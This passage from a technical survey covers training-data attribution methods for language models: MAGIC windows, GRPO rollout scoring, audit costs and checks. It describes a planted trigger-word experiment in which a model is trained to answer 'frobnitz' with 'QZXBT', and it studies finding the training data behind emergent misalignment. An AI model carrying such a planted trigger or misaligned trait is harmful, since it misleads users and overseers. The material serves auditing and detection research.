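*MathaMAGICal*, a study from November 2026, tested MAGIC on much longer runs. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

- worked examples, which solve a two-step problem in the same format as the test
- primitive facts, which are separate single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176
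- verbal procedures, which describe the solution in sentences
- code traces, which write it as lines of code

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 add-then-multiply problems, and models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. F was the loss on the written solutions, and each block of 512 tokens had its own score. A positive score therefore means the block is harmful and removing it should lower the loss.

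For the 86M model, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ to 10⁶⁶, which exceeds the usual 32-bit format's maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸. *MathaMAGICal* reports that 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined as a result. These scores probably belong mostly to early training data, since the calculation runs backward.

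A 64-bit format could hold a value of 10⁶⁶, but using it would not improve the predictions. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which would mean that removing one block changes the loss by that amount. Losses of this kind are normally in the single digits.

The researchers then clipped the running derivative, scaling it down whenever it became too large. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Clipping at one step also shrinks the contributions of all earlier steps, so scores from different parts of the run are no longer on the same scale and the result is not the derivative of F. The researchers also tried changing the training recipe, but they found none with which the model learned the arithmetic and the scores for the full run were stable. With a larger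 damping constant inside Adam's square root, for example, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe.

### What worked over 100 steps

The researchers next limited MAGIC to short windows. They took checkpoints from the 152M run, trained each for 100 more steps on blocks not yet used in its training, and computed scores for those steps alone. To test the scores, they repeated each window 48 times with a random 1% of its blocks removed and measured the loss on eight of the held-out problems.

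| Checkpoint | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Step 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Step 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Step 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The predictions were least accurate where the skill was just appearing, which is probably the stage an auditor would most want to explain. Attribution within the windows also explains a fall in loss but not the jump in accuracy, because the number of problems solved hardly changed there.

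For comparison, the researchers multiplied each block's gradient by the gradient of F at the window's first checkpoint. This score's LDS was only 0.21 and 0.13 on two 152M windows, and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four 86M windows. It ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks plausible but didn't match retraining. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of following later updates, because the gradient product also ignores Adam's rescaling. SOURCE would have been a stronger baseline, but it exceeded the researchers' computing budget.

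Longer windows failed. The 86M results show how quickly:

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

The likely cause of the last result is the straight-line assumption, whose error accumulates over the remaining steps, as Deng and colleagues found for AdamW-influence. Overflow can't explain the result, because at the full run's rate of growth the derivative would increase only five- to sevenfold over 400 steps.

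However, several settings changed together. At 256 blocks per step, a longer window also processed more data. When the researchers varied the batch size, they kept the total amount of data fixed, so smaller batches meant more steps. A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08, but it must therefore have had about 200 steps. The better results at 152M can't be attributed to model size, because the researchers never ran the 86M model with the same settings, 100 steps at 512 blocks per step. The number of steps looks like the main factor, since both 200-step windows did badly and the 128-block window did well at 100 steps, but *MathaMAGICal* doesn't isolate any one cause.

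### Families that both help and harm

To compare the data families, the researchers looked at the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful. They divided each family's share of these tails by its share of the window, so chance would give a value of 1. They also deleted whole families, removing 3,200 of 25,600 blocks. They then trained on the rest for eight passes from the checkpoint at step 2,114, with three seeds for each deletion.

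| Family | Helpful tail | Harmful tail | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts are common in both tails because their scores vary widely around an average near zero. The test uses arithmetic in the worked-example format, so a block of that kind has a large effect on F in one direction or the other. Most web text barely affects F, so it falls in the middle. Family averages were small and changed sign between windows.

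The family of worked examples had an average score near zero, but without it the model lost even the 17 problems it could solve at the start. A block's score measures the effect of a small change in its weight while thousands of similar blocks remain and can make up for the change. Deleting the family removes all of those blocks. Part of the loss may reflect the answer format rather than the arithmetic, since only worked examples used the format the test required.

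Among the four arithmetic families, those with a larger share of the helpful tail were more harmful to delete. But the families rank in the same order in the harmful tail, so an auditor who looked only there might have concluded that deleting worked examples would help most. Tail shares measure how strongly a family can affect F, but not in which direction.

The deletions also changed the share of arithmetic in the data, from 50% to 42.9% when an arithmetic family was removed and to 57.1% when the same number of web blocks was removed. The gain after deleting web text may therefore come from the higher share of arithmetic, and part of the small losses after deleting code traces or verbal procedures may come from the lower share.

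To check whether block rankings transfer between runs, the researchers scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Noisy estimates can't be the main reason, because the scores from the large-batch window and the Muon window each predicted retraining results in their own window well (LDS above 0.8), yet the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.012. Changing the optimizer or batch size changes both the state of the model when it trains on a block and the later updates that carry the block's effect forward. Worked examples and primitive facts remained highly concentrated in the tails across these changes, so this family pattern is a better guide to a new run than a list of individual blocks.

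### Why window scores can't be added into a full-run verdict

The scores from the four 100-step windows can't be added up to score the original run, because the windows are new continuations rather than pieces of that run. They used unseen data, a constant learning rate and 512 blocks per step, while the original run used a falling learning rate and 64 blocks per step.

Windows that covered the actual run would have a different problem. Each window measures F at its own end, so its scores omit what later training does to an effect, including any reversal. To account for later training, we would have to replace F in each window with a measure of how the window's final state affects F at the end of the run. By the chain rule, the scores would then add up to the full-run metagradient. But that measure is the same running derivative that overflowed.

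The sum would also be hard to interpret because the early windows would outweigh the late ones, even though the late effects were larger relative to the remaining loss. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by about 0.00027 in the first window and 0.000006 in the last, a 44-fold drop, because the loss itself had fallen about 600-fold.

*MathaMAGICal* also includes an experiment that shows what windows miss. The researchers pretrained one 86M model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset. They then trained both models on the same arithmetic data for 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Windows within the arithmetic phase reached an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996, and worked examples were prominent in both tails for both models. But scores from those windows cover only the arithmetic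 data, so no sum of them could attribute the difference in results to pretraining, which caused it.

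## BehaviorTrace: tracing a planted behavior in reinforcement learning

The methods so far mostly assume that the training data exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own data during training. It samples several answers (rollouts) to each prompt, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. A rollout's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Apart from some averaging and clipping, rollout y moves the parameters by ηA∇log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of generating y. This update makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

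### The advantage and the sign of a score

The first-order score of a rollout is therefore

ηA ∇F · ∇log p(y)

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If one failed rollout has a gradient product of +2, making that rollout more likely would raise F. But the update makes it less likely, so its contribution is about −1.15η. A score that leaves out the advantage would be +2η, which has the wrong sign.

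A rollout's text doesn't show the sign of its advantage. As *CoRPO* (2025) points out, the sign depends on whether the rollout's reward is above its group's average, not on whether the rollout is correct.

A negative advantage for one answer can also change the probability of other answers. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied single GRPO updates to math questions and found that some updates made the correct answers less likely. The cause was often an incorrect answer that was nearly right. Its gradient resembles that of the correct answers, so penalizing it lowers their probability too.

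Some methods keep the advantage by using the gradient of the rollout's actual training loss. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, did this for PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with an additional network. They scored each rollout by multiplying its gradient by the gradient of the loss on human-written solutions, then dropped rollouts with negative scores and gave more weight to those with high scores. Exact-match accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO in all 15 reported pairings of model and benchmark. However, the filter also adds information from the human solutions to training, so the gain doesn't establish that individual scores had the right signs.

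The advantage can itself be wrong. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, studied PPO in small games and found that the most harmful training records often had inaccurate advantage estimates. In a grid-navigation game, many of these estimates had the opposite sign from an average over simulated continuations. A negative score can be correct for such a record, because the record pushed the model the wrong way.

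### A planted trigger word

To test whether scores identify the responsible rollouts, a researcher needs a behavior with a known cause. In October 2026, Amit Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, a set of such tests, with the paper *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short supervised warm-up on ten examples introduced the association. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 GRPO steps with 16 rollouts per step, in groups of four.

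During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. A good method should find the rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of the total. Nautiyal ran the experiment with three random seeds, and the final models produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

A closely matched earlier setup gives evidence that the boosted rollouts cause the behavior. Retraining without them lowered the rate on the test prompts by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 across three seeds, or seven, three and six prompts out of 20. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random did not change the rate on any seed. The earlier setup used the same bonus, eligibility rate and number of steps, but the bonus was available throughout training instead of only in the early window. These runs also predate Nautiyal's checks for accidentally resumed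 or incomplete runs. The test therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how much the early rollouts contributed in the main experiment. The warm-up also mattered, since one seed's model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of prompts after the removal.

The planted behavior also shows why an attribution score should include the advantage. Between 43% and 47% of early rollouts received the bonus, and only half were eligible, so about 86% to 94% of eligible rollouts must have contained QZXBT. Suppose all four rollouts in a group contain the word, two get the bonus, and their rewards are otherwise equal. The advantages are then +1 for the two with the bonus and −1 for the two without it. Training on the two without the bonus lowers the word's probability even though they contain it, but a score that left out the advantage would count them as raising it.

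### Scores that find steps but not rollouts

Nautiyal first computed one gradient per training step and gave every rollout in a step the same score. The targeted methods compared this gradient with the gradient of producing QZXBT. A control used no target and ranked steps by the size of their gradients. The table shows the share of the N top-ranked rollouts that were boosted, where N is the total number of boosted rollouts.

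| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Cosine with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, gradient size alone, did about as well, and on two of the three seeds it did better than every targeted method. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with the bonus tended to have larger gradients. The ranking therefore shows only that the model was learning something at those steps.

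Even a perfect target couldn't have fixed this. If 8 of a step's 16 rollouts are boosted and all 16 share one score, any selection from that step is right half the time on average. A method can beat chance only by favoring steps that happen to contain more boosted rollouts. Within the first 200 steps, chance was 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432, and every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

Distinguishing between rollouts requires a gradient for each one. The training logs stored only hashes of the text, so Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the checkpoints at step 100, then tested whether a method ranked a rollout containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it, with 0.5 as chance. This measures whether a score detects the behavior in a rollout, not whether the rollout taught the model that behavior.

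Fluency was a problem because 82% to 93% of answers contained QZXBT by step 100, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking rollouts by average log-probability per token scored 0.72 to 0.80 and did at least as well as every gradient method on the same rollouts. Nautiyal then adjusted for fluency and compared each gradient's direction (its cosine with the target) with its size.

| Seed | Rollouts | Direction | Size |
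|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 0 | Regenerated | 0.446 | 0.667 |
| 1 | Original | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 1 | Regenerated | 0.526 | 0.581 |
| 2 | Original | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Size did better on seeds 0 and 2, and direction did better on seed 1. But the order on seed 1 reversed when the same model generated a new set of rollouts. The new direction score, 0.526, lies outside the original set's 95% interval of 0.548 to 0.700. That interval covers only the uncertainty from resampling one set of rollouts, so it was too narrow to show how much the score could change with a new set.

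### A target from the wrong context

A score can also fail because its F doesn't match the behavior. Nautiyal compared a target built from the gradient of QZXBT where the word occurred in the model's answers with one built from an artificial answer that began with QZXBT. The table gives the cosine between each target and the gradient of the trigger word's tokens.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
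|---|---|---|---|
| Word where it really occurred | +0.230 | +0.114 | +0.295 |
| Artificial answer | −0.027 | +0.002 | −0.111 |

On seed 2, the artificial target would have given these tokens the wrong sign, even though both targets are gradients of producing the same word. The product of two gradients depends partly on each layer's inputs, as in the formula behind In-Run Data Shapley's fast scores. Those inputs depend on the preceding text, so a different context can shrink the product or reverse its sign.

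Some of the alignment with the realistic target is expected, because both gradients come from the same word in similar answers. The effect also disappeared in the gradient of a whole answer, where QZXBT accounts for only a few tokens. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring rollouts, at least for a behavior that consists of one distinctive word. It's less clear how this would help with a behavior such as flattery, which can extend over an entire answer.

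An earlier version of the software failed because it kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens but did not include the trigger word's. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers while approximately preserving dot products.

### When the model generates its own data

Removing a rollout raises another difficulty. A rollout changes the model, and the changed model then writes different rollouts. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals that are the same for a fixed data set:

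- Replay skips the update from one experience but trains on the same later data as the recorded run.
- Intervention also skips the update, but lets the altered model generate its later data afresh.

SGD-influence and MAGIC estimate replay effects. To write down the difference, let ε be a change in the experience's weight, where −1 means skipping its update. Let Q_ε(c) be the probability of a sequence c of later data, and F_ε(c) the final value of F after training on c. The expected final value is the sum of Q_ε(c)F_ε(c) over all sequences, and its derivative at ε = 0 is

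Σ_c Q₀(c) F′(c) + Σ_c Q′(c) F₀(c)

The part containing F′ is the average replay effect. The part containing Q′ comes from the change in the data the model generates, and replay leaves it out.

In Rege's simplest example, the replay effect is zero. An experience leaves the model's only parameter θ at 0, and skipping it leaves θ at −1. The model then generates 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^{−γθ}) and 0 otherwise, and F is that number. Under replay, the recorded number stays the same, so F doesn't change. Under intervention, skipping the experience changes the average F from 0.5 to 0.018 if γ = 4, or to 0.982 if γ = −4. In the recorded run θ is 0, so the probability is 0.5 for any γ, and the recorded data can't reveal even the sign of the effect, however many runs they cover.

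Replay can also give a nonzero result with the wrong sign. Rege proves this for a learner that pulls lever 1 with probability p and lever 2 otherwise. After a reward, the learner raises the log-odds of the lever it pulled by η divided by that lever's probability. Suppose both levers always give a reward, p starts at 0.25, and a first pull of lever 1 raises p to 0.5. The learner then pulls once more with η = 1.5, and F is the final p.

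| Second pull | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Lever 2 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Average under replay | 0.500 | 0.518 |
| Average under intervention | 0.500 | 0.281 |

Replay keeps the recorded 50% chance of each second pull. Skipping the first update then appears to raise F, because a reward from an unlikely lever has a larger effect. But without that update the learner would pull lever 1 only 25% of the time, so the average F would actually fall. (Rege also explains the reversal with a story about an unrewarded pull, but under this update rule an unrewarded pull changes nothing.)

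### When recorded data are enough

Replay gives the right average if the later data don't depend on the model, as in ordinary training on a fixed data set. If they do, recorded data can still suffice when the model affects the later data, the prompts and the reward rule only through its own choices, whose probabilities are known. An analyst can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce it. The analyst also needs to know the update rule, be able to compute F, and have recorded data that cover everything the altered model might generate.

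GRPO with fixed prompts and a fixed reward program seems to meet the condition on how the model affects its data. The formula is still hard to apply in practice because it averages over many possible continuations, and an auditor usually has a single run. The weights also multiply over every later token, so after thousands of rollouts a few continuations would probably dominate the average.

Small updates make the problem less serious. For the two-lever learner, Rege proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided p stays away from 0 and 1. But the bound grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. Language models often give tokens probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so it isn't clear that a similar guarantee would hold for them.

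Experiments in *RL-IF* suggest that the omitted effect through later data is sometimes small. Its method estimates an experience's effect through later updates and, separately, through the later data it changes. *RL-IF* tests this on two simulated robots over two rounds of PPO, with the retrained models generating new data in the second round. Including the effect through later data barely changed the linear datamodeling score, which went from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and stayed at 0.218 for the other. But these scores are low, so both versions miss most of what determines the retraining results. Two rounds also give altered data little time to accumulate.

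## What each method costs and what an auditor can rely on

Compute can be measured in ordinary training steps. Each step consists of a forward pass over the batch and a backward pass that takes about twice as long, so a forward pass alone takes about a third of a step. With Adam, saving the full training state means storing three numbers per parameter (the parameter itself and two running averages), which take 12 bytes in the usual 32-bit format. For a model with a billion parameters, each saved state takes 12 GB, while the parameters alone take 4 GB.

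### Costs in training steps

Measuring the behavior function F at a checkpoint takes one forward pass over the test prompts and no gradients. Each additional behavior takes another forward pass. An auditor can choose the behavior after training, but only if someone kept the checkpoints.

In-Run Data Shapley adds the text that defines the behavior to every training batch. Wang and colleagues timed it on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) using one 80 GB A100 GPU, where a full training run took about four days. Computing first-order values barely increased the running time, and computing second-order values roughly doubled it. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing a separate gradient for each example. The extra text has to fit in GPU memory with the batch, or the developer must process the batch in pieces, which takes longer. In-Run Data Shapley is the only method here that requires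 choosing the behavior before training. If the behavior becomes known later, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved checkpoints, but that skips most steps, as TracInCP does.

Path integration needs the gradient of F at about two points per step, so the compute it takes depends on F. Lan and colleagues used the loss on the whole training set, the choice that takes the most compute. For a ResNet-20 with 273,000 parameters, the gradients took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GTX 1080 Ti, or 25 to 28 GPU-hours for 5,000 steps, compared with about two hours for training. If F covers only as many prompts as a training batch has examples, each gradient takes about as much compute as one training step. Storage can become the bigger problem. Storing one score per parameter per step took about 6 GB for the ResNet run but would take 40 TB for a billion parameters and 10,000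 steps, so an auditor of a large model would have to sum the scores by layer while computing them.

AdamW-influence needs a table of 3p² numbers for p parameters. The table would take about 185 million GB for all of GPT-2, but only about 3 MB for the random subsets of 512 parameters that Deng and colleagues used. Computing a separate gradient for every training example then probably takes more resources than the table. Once the auditor has these results, each new behavior needs only one more gradient, plus a dot product for each training example.

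AA-Score can also score new behaviors with dot products. It needs a curvature product (the Hessian times a vector) for each step from the start of the stage onward, and each product takes roughly as much compute as two gradients. SOURCE needs each example's gradient at every saved checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it makes about six passes over the training data, and it must also estimate curvature. Retraining requires a full run for every subset removed, but an auditor can test each retrained model on any number of behaviors.

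### Replay from sparse checkpoints

MAGIC's backward pass needs the state at every training step, in reverse order. For a model with a billion parameters trained for 10,000 steps, storing every state would take 120 TB. An auditor can save every hundredth state and rerun training in 100-step blocks, starting with the last. Each rerun recovers that block's 100 states, which the backward pass uses and then discards. This method stores at most about 200 states at once (2.4 TB) and requires the compute of one extra training run. Dividing the blocks again, with about 22 saved states at each of three levels, reduces storage to about 65 states (780 GB) but requires two extra runs instead of one. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm continues this nesting, so the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

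The replay has to reproduce the original run, which requires the same data order, random seeds and optimizer state. An auditor can check this by comparing the end of each replayed block with the next saved checkpoint, which takes almost no extra compute.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a sketching method that shares MAGIC's backward passes among many behaviors. The MAGIC scores for a behavior q are v_qᵀJ, where v_q is the gradient of q at the final model and J is the matrix describing how each example's weight changes the final parameters. The scores are linear in v_q, so a backward pass that starts from a mixture of several behaviors' gradients returns the same mixture of their scores. After B passes, the method approximates each behavior's scores by the closest combination of the B measured mixtures.

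Finding that combination requires the dot product of each behavior's unknown scores with a measured mixture u, which equals v_q · (Juᵀ). The vector Juᵀ is the same for every behavior, and one forward pass through training computes it by propagating a small perturbation. Each backward pass also needs one of these forward passes, despite the abstract's claim of "no extra cost".

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of sketching on 500 behaviors. With 100 backward passes, the version that better predicted retraining results reached an LDS of 0.45 for a 10-million-parameter ResNet-9 and 0.55 for a 92-million-parameter language model. With 50 passes, it reached 0.34 and 0.39. Computing exact scores for all 500 behaviors gave an LDS of 0.91 and 0.995. An auditor with a few important behaviors to check should therefore compute exact scores for those and use sketching for broad surveys.

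The other version minimizes the total squared error, which can be low even when results for most behaviors are poor. With 1,000 image behaviors and 500 passes, its overall relative error was 0.45%, but the average error per behavior was 45%. The scores of a quarter of the behaviors made up 99% of the total. The lengths of the gradients v_q predicted this imbalance almost perfectly, so an auditor can check for it before running any backward passes.

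### The methods side by side

| Method | Question answered | What the scores sum to | Cost | Largest model checked against retraining | Known cause of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | When did F change? | Measured change | One forward pass per checkpoint | None needed | None for a block's total |
| First-order in-run Shapley | Which examples moved F at their own step? | Straight-line prediction for plain SGD | Almost no extra time | GPT-2, 124M (one group removed) | Curvature, wrong optimizer |
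| Second-order in-run Shapley | The same, including interactions within the batch | Quadratic prediction for plain SGD | About one extra training run | GPT-2, 124M (one group removed) | Higher-order terms, wrong optimizer |
| Path integration | Which parameters or parts of an update moved F? | Measured change, up to integration error | About two gradients of F per step | AllCNN, 1.4M (one layer frozen) | Too few points on a sharply curved step |
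| AdamW-influence | What if one step had left out this example? | About zero | One gradient per example, then a dot product per behavior | Llama 3.2, 1B | Linearization error over many steps |
| AA-Score | What if training had skipped this stage? | No fixed total | One curvature product per step from the stage onward | A Gemma-3 model | Interactions between a stage's steps |
| SOURCE | What if this example had been missing, on average over batch orders? | No fixed total | One pass over the data per checkpoint, plus curvature | GPT-2, 124M | Overshooting, gradients that reverse within a segment |
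| MAGIC | What if these examples had been missing from this run? | Zero with Adam | One replay and backward pass per behavior | 7B with a small add-on (one group removed) | Effects that are not linear in the example's weight |
| Retraining | The same, by direct measurement | No fixed total | One run per subset | None needed | Noise between runs |

### The residual as an alarm

When a method divides the observed change among steps, an auditor can detect some errors with little computation by checking the residual, which is the measured change in F minus the sum of the scores. If n scores leave a residual R, their errors add up to R, so at least one score is wrong by |R|/n or more. In Lan and colleagues' ResNet run with SGD, the average error per step was 0.010 for first-order scores and 0.00001 for the path integral, so an auditor checking the residual would have noticed the first-order errors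 almost immediately.

Errors that cancel over a whole run can still show up in the residuals for shorter stretches. Suppose F changes by +0.6, −0.4, +1.5 and +0.3 over four blocks of training, for a total of +2.0. A method gives the blocks scores of −0.2, +0.4, +1.5 and +0.3, which also sum to +2.0. The residual for the run is zero, even though the first two scores have the wrong sign. The residuals for the separate blocks are +0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0.

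An auditor should therefore compute residuals over the shortest stretches the checkpoints allow, down to single steps. Errors that cancel among examples in the same batch will still go undetected.

The residual doesn't apply to scores that estimate the effect of removing examples. For Adam runs, an auditor can instead check that the MAGIC or AdamW-influence scores for all examples at all steps sum to about zero. A sum far from zero suggests a bug or a damping constant large enough to matter.

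### A budget for a 10,000-step run

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps with AdamW and 128 examples per batch. F is an average over 128 prompts of similar length. The developer saves the full state at the start and every 100 steps, which takes 1.2 TB. F rises by 2.0, and 1.7 of that rise happens between steps 4,100 and 4,400. An auditor could proceed as follows, with costs in training steps:

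1. Measure F at all 101 checkpoints. This costs about 34 steps and shows when F rose, to within 100 steps, but not which examples were responsible.
2. Integrate over the 300 steps where F moved. Replaying them costs 300, the gradients of F cost 600, and dividing each update among its examples and the optimizer's history costs perhaps 300 more. The result is a division of the 1.7 that the auditor can check with residuals, but it doesn't predict what removing an example would do.
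3. Run MAGIC on the 100-step block with the largest rise. Allowing five steps' work for each step of the window, this costs 500. It estimates how removing each of 12,800 examples would change F at the end of the window. Since windows of this length aren't always reliable, the auditor also reruns the window 20 times with a random 1% of the examples removed, for another 2,000.
4. Retrain from step 4,100 to the end without a selected group of examples. Three runs without the group and three without an equal number of random examples cost 35,400. They measure the group's effect on the final model and show whether it exceeds the noise.

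The total is about 39,100 steps, or 3.9 times the original run, and retraining accounts for 90% of it. The first three stages together take 37% as many steps as the original run. If the selected examples also appeared before step 4,100, the six retraining runs have to start from the beginning, which raises retraining to 60,000 steps.

The effect of a group of 100 examples may be indistinguishable from noise after 5,600 further steps, so a null result could mean only that the group was too small. Removing similar examples from the whole data set would be a stronger test, but it would take more compute.

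### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested what happens when a developer acts on influence scores. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. For F, they used the average log-likelihood of declining to answer over 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They scored the training examples with influence functions at the final model, selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring, and retrained after changing one group at a time.

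Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had no reliable advantage over doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these changes, so the result is direct evidence against relying on the signs of their scores.

Replacing the examples' responses with refusals had a much larger effect. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model originally declined to answer 46.9% of unanswerable questions. The rate rose to 50.2% after rewriting random examples, 59.7% after rewriting the highest-scoring ones and 63.3% after rewriting the lowest-scoring ones. The model also over-refused somewhat, as the share of its refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% and 68%. Rewriting responses to encourage answering lowered the refusal rate,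 again by more when the examples were chosen by score than when they were chosen at random.

Rewriting examples worked at both ends of the ranking. In a comparison on the smallest model, selecting examples by the absolute value of the score worked about as well as using the sign. The scores were evidently useful for finding examples where a new response would have a large effect. But as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, rewriting replaces an example's gradient with a different one, so its success can't confirm the score's prediction about the original example. An auditor therefore can't rely on a successful rewriting experiment as proof that the original data caused the behavior.

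The failure of deletion here doesn't necessarily apply to methods that follow the training run. For example, Quirke and colleagues saw the predicted effect when they deleted the tokens with the highest MAGIC scores.

### Concept-based scores for emergent misalignment

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) looked for a way to use less computation to find training data that causes emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They represented a trait such as "evil" as a direction in the model's internal activations. Concept Influence is an influence function whose F is the strength of the activations along that direction, instead of the log-probability of a particular answer.

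Two approximations avoid gradients. Vector Filter scores a training example by how strongly its text activates the direction. Projection Difference subtracts from that score the activation for the answer the model would have given anyway, so an example scores highly only if it would push the model toward the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with an ordinary influence function. The last two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

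Kowal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four data sets, each half benign and half harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often made the trait worse than training on everything. Concept Influence gave the best results for the "evil" trait on all four data sets. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the behavior, as with misaligned opinions, but sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions with planted mistakes, which don't look evil even if training on many of them makes the model behave that way.

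They also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all of the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

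### Screening and retraining

Retraining tests one group of examples at a time, so an auditor needs a way to choose the group. At the measured speeds, Vector Filter would score a million examples in about 16 hours, while the influence function would take 13 days. A screen can get the signs and sizes of effects wrong as long as it puts most of the responsible data among the candidates, because retraining can reject the false alarms. Developers may also be able to screen with a smaller model. Luo and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2's ranking to select examples for the three larger models, and rewriting those examples generally had more effect than rewriting random ones.

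The main argument for requiring retraining is that a plausible ranking can misidentify causes. Luo and colleagues' scores picked out examples about unanswerable questions, as an auditor would expect, but deleting those examples had no reliable effect. In BehaviorTrace, gradient size alone found the rewarded steps about as well as the targeted scores did. Theoretical guarantees don't yet solve this problem. For example, AA-Score's error bound is too loose to guarantee that a score has the correct sign.

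Retraining can't find data that the screen missed, though. If an auditor screened the flawed mathematics solutions with Vector Filter alone, removing the flagged examples might change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly clear the whole data set. Adding a gradient-based screen and removing entire data sources in some retraining runs would reduce that risk.

Screening alone seems enough for deciding which documents to read first, or for filtering when a developer has far more data than needed and can lose some good examples without much harm. Before accepting a claim that particular data caused a behavior, or that deleting the data would remove it, an auditor should require retraining with a random-removal control.
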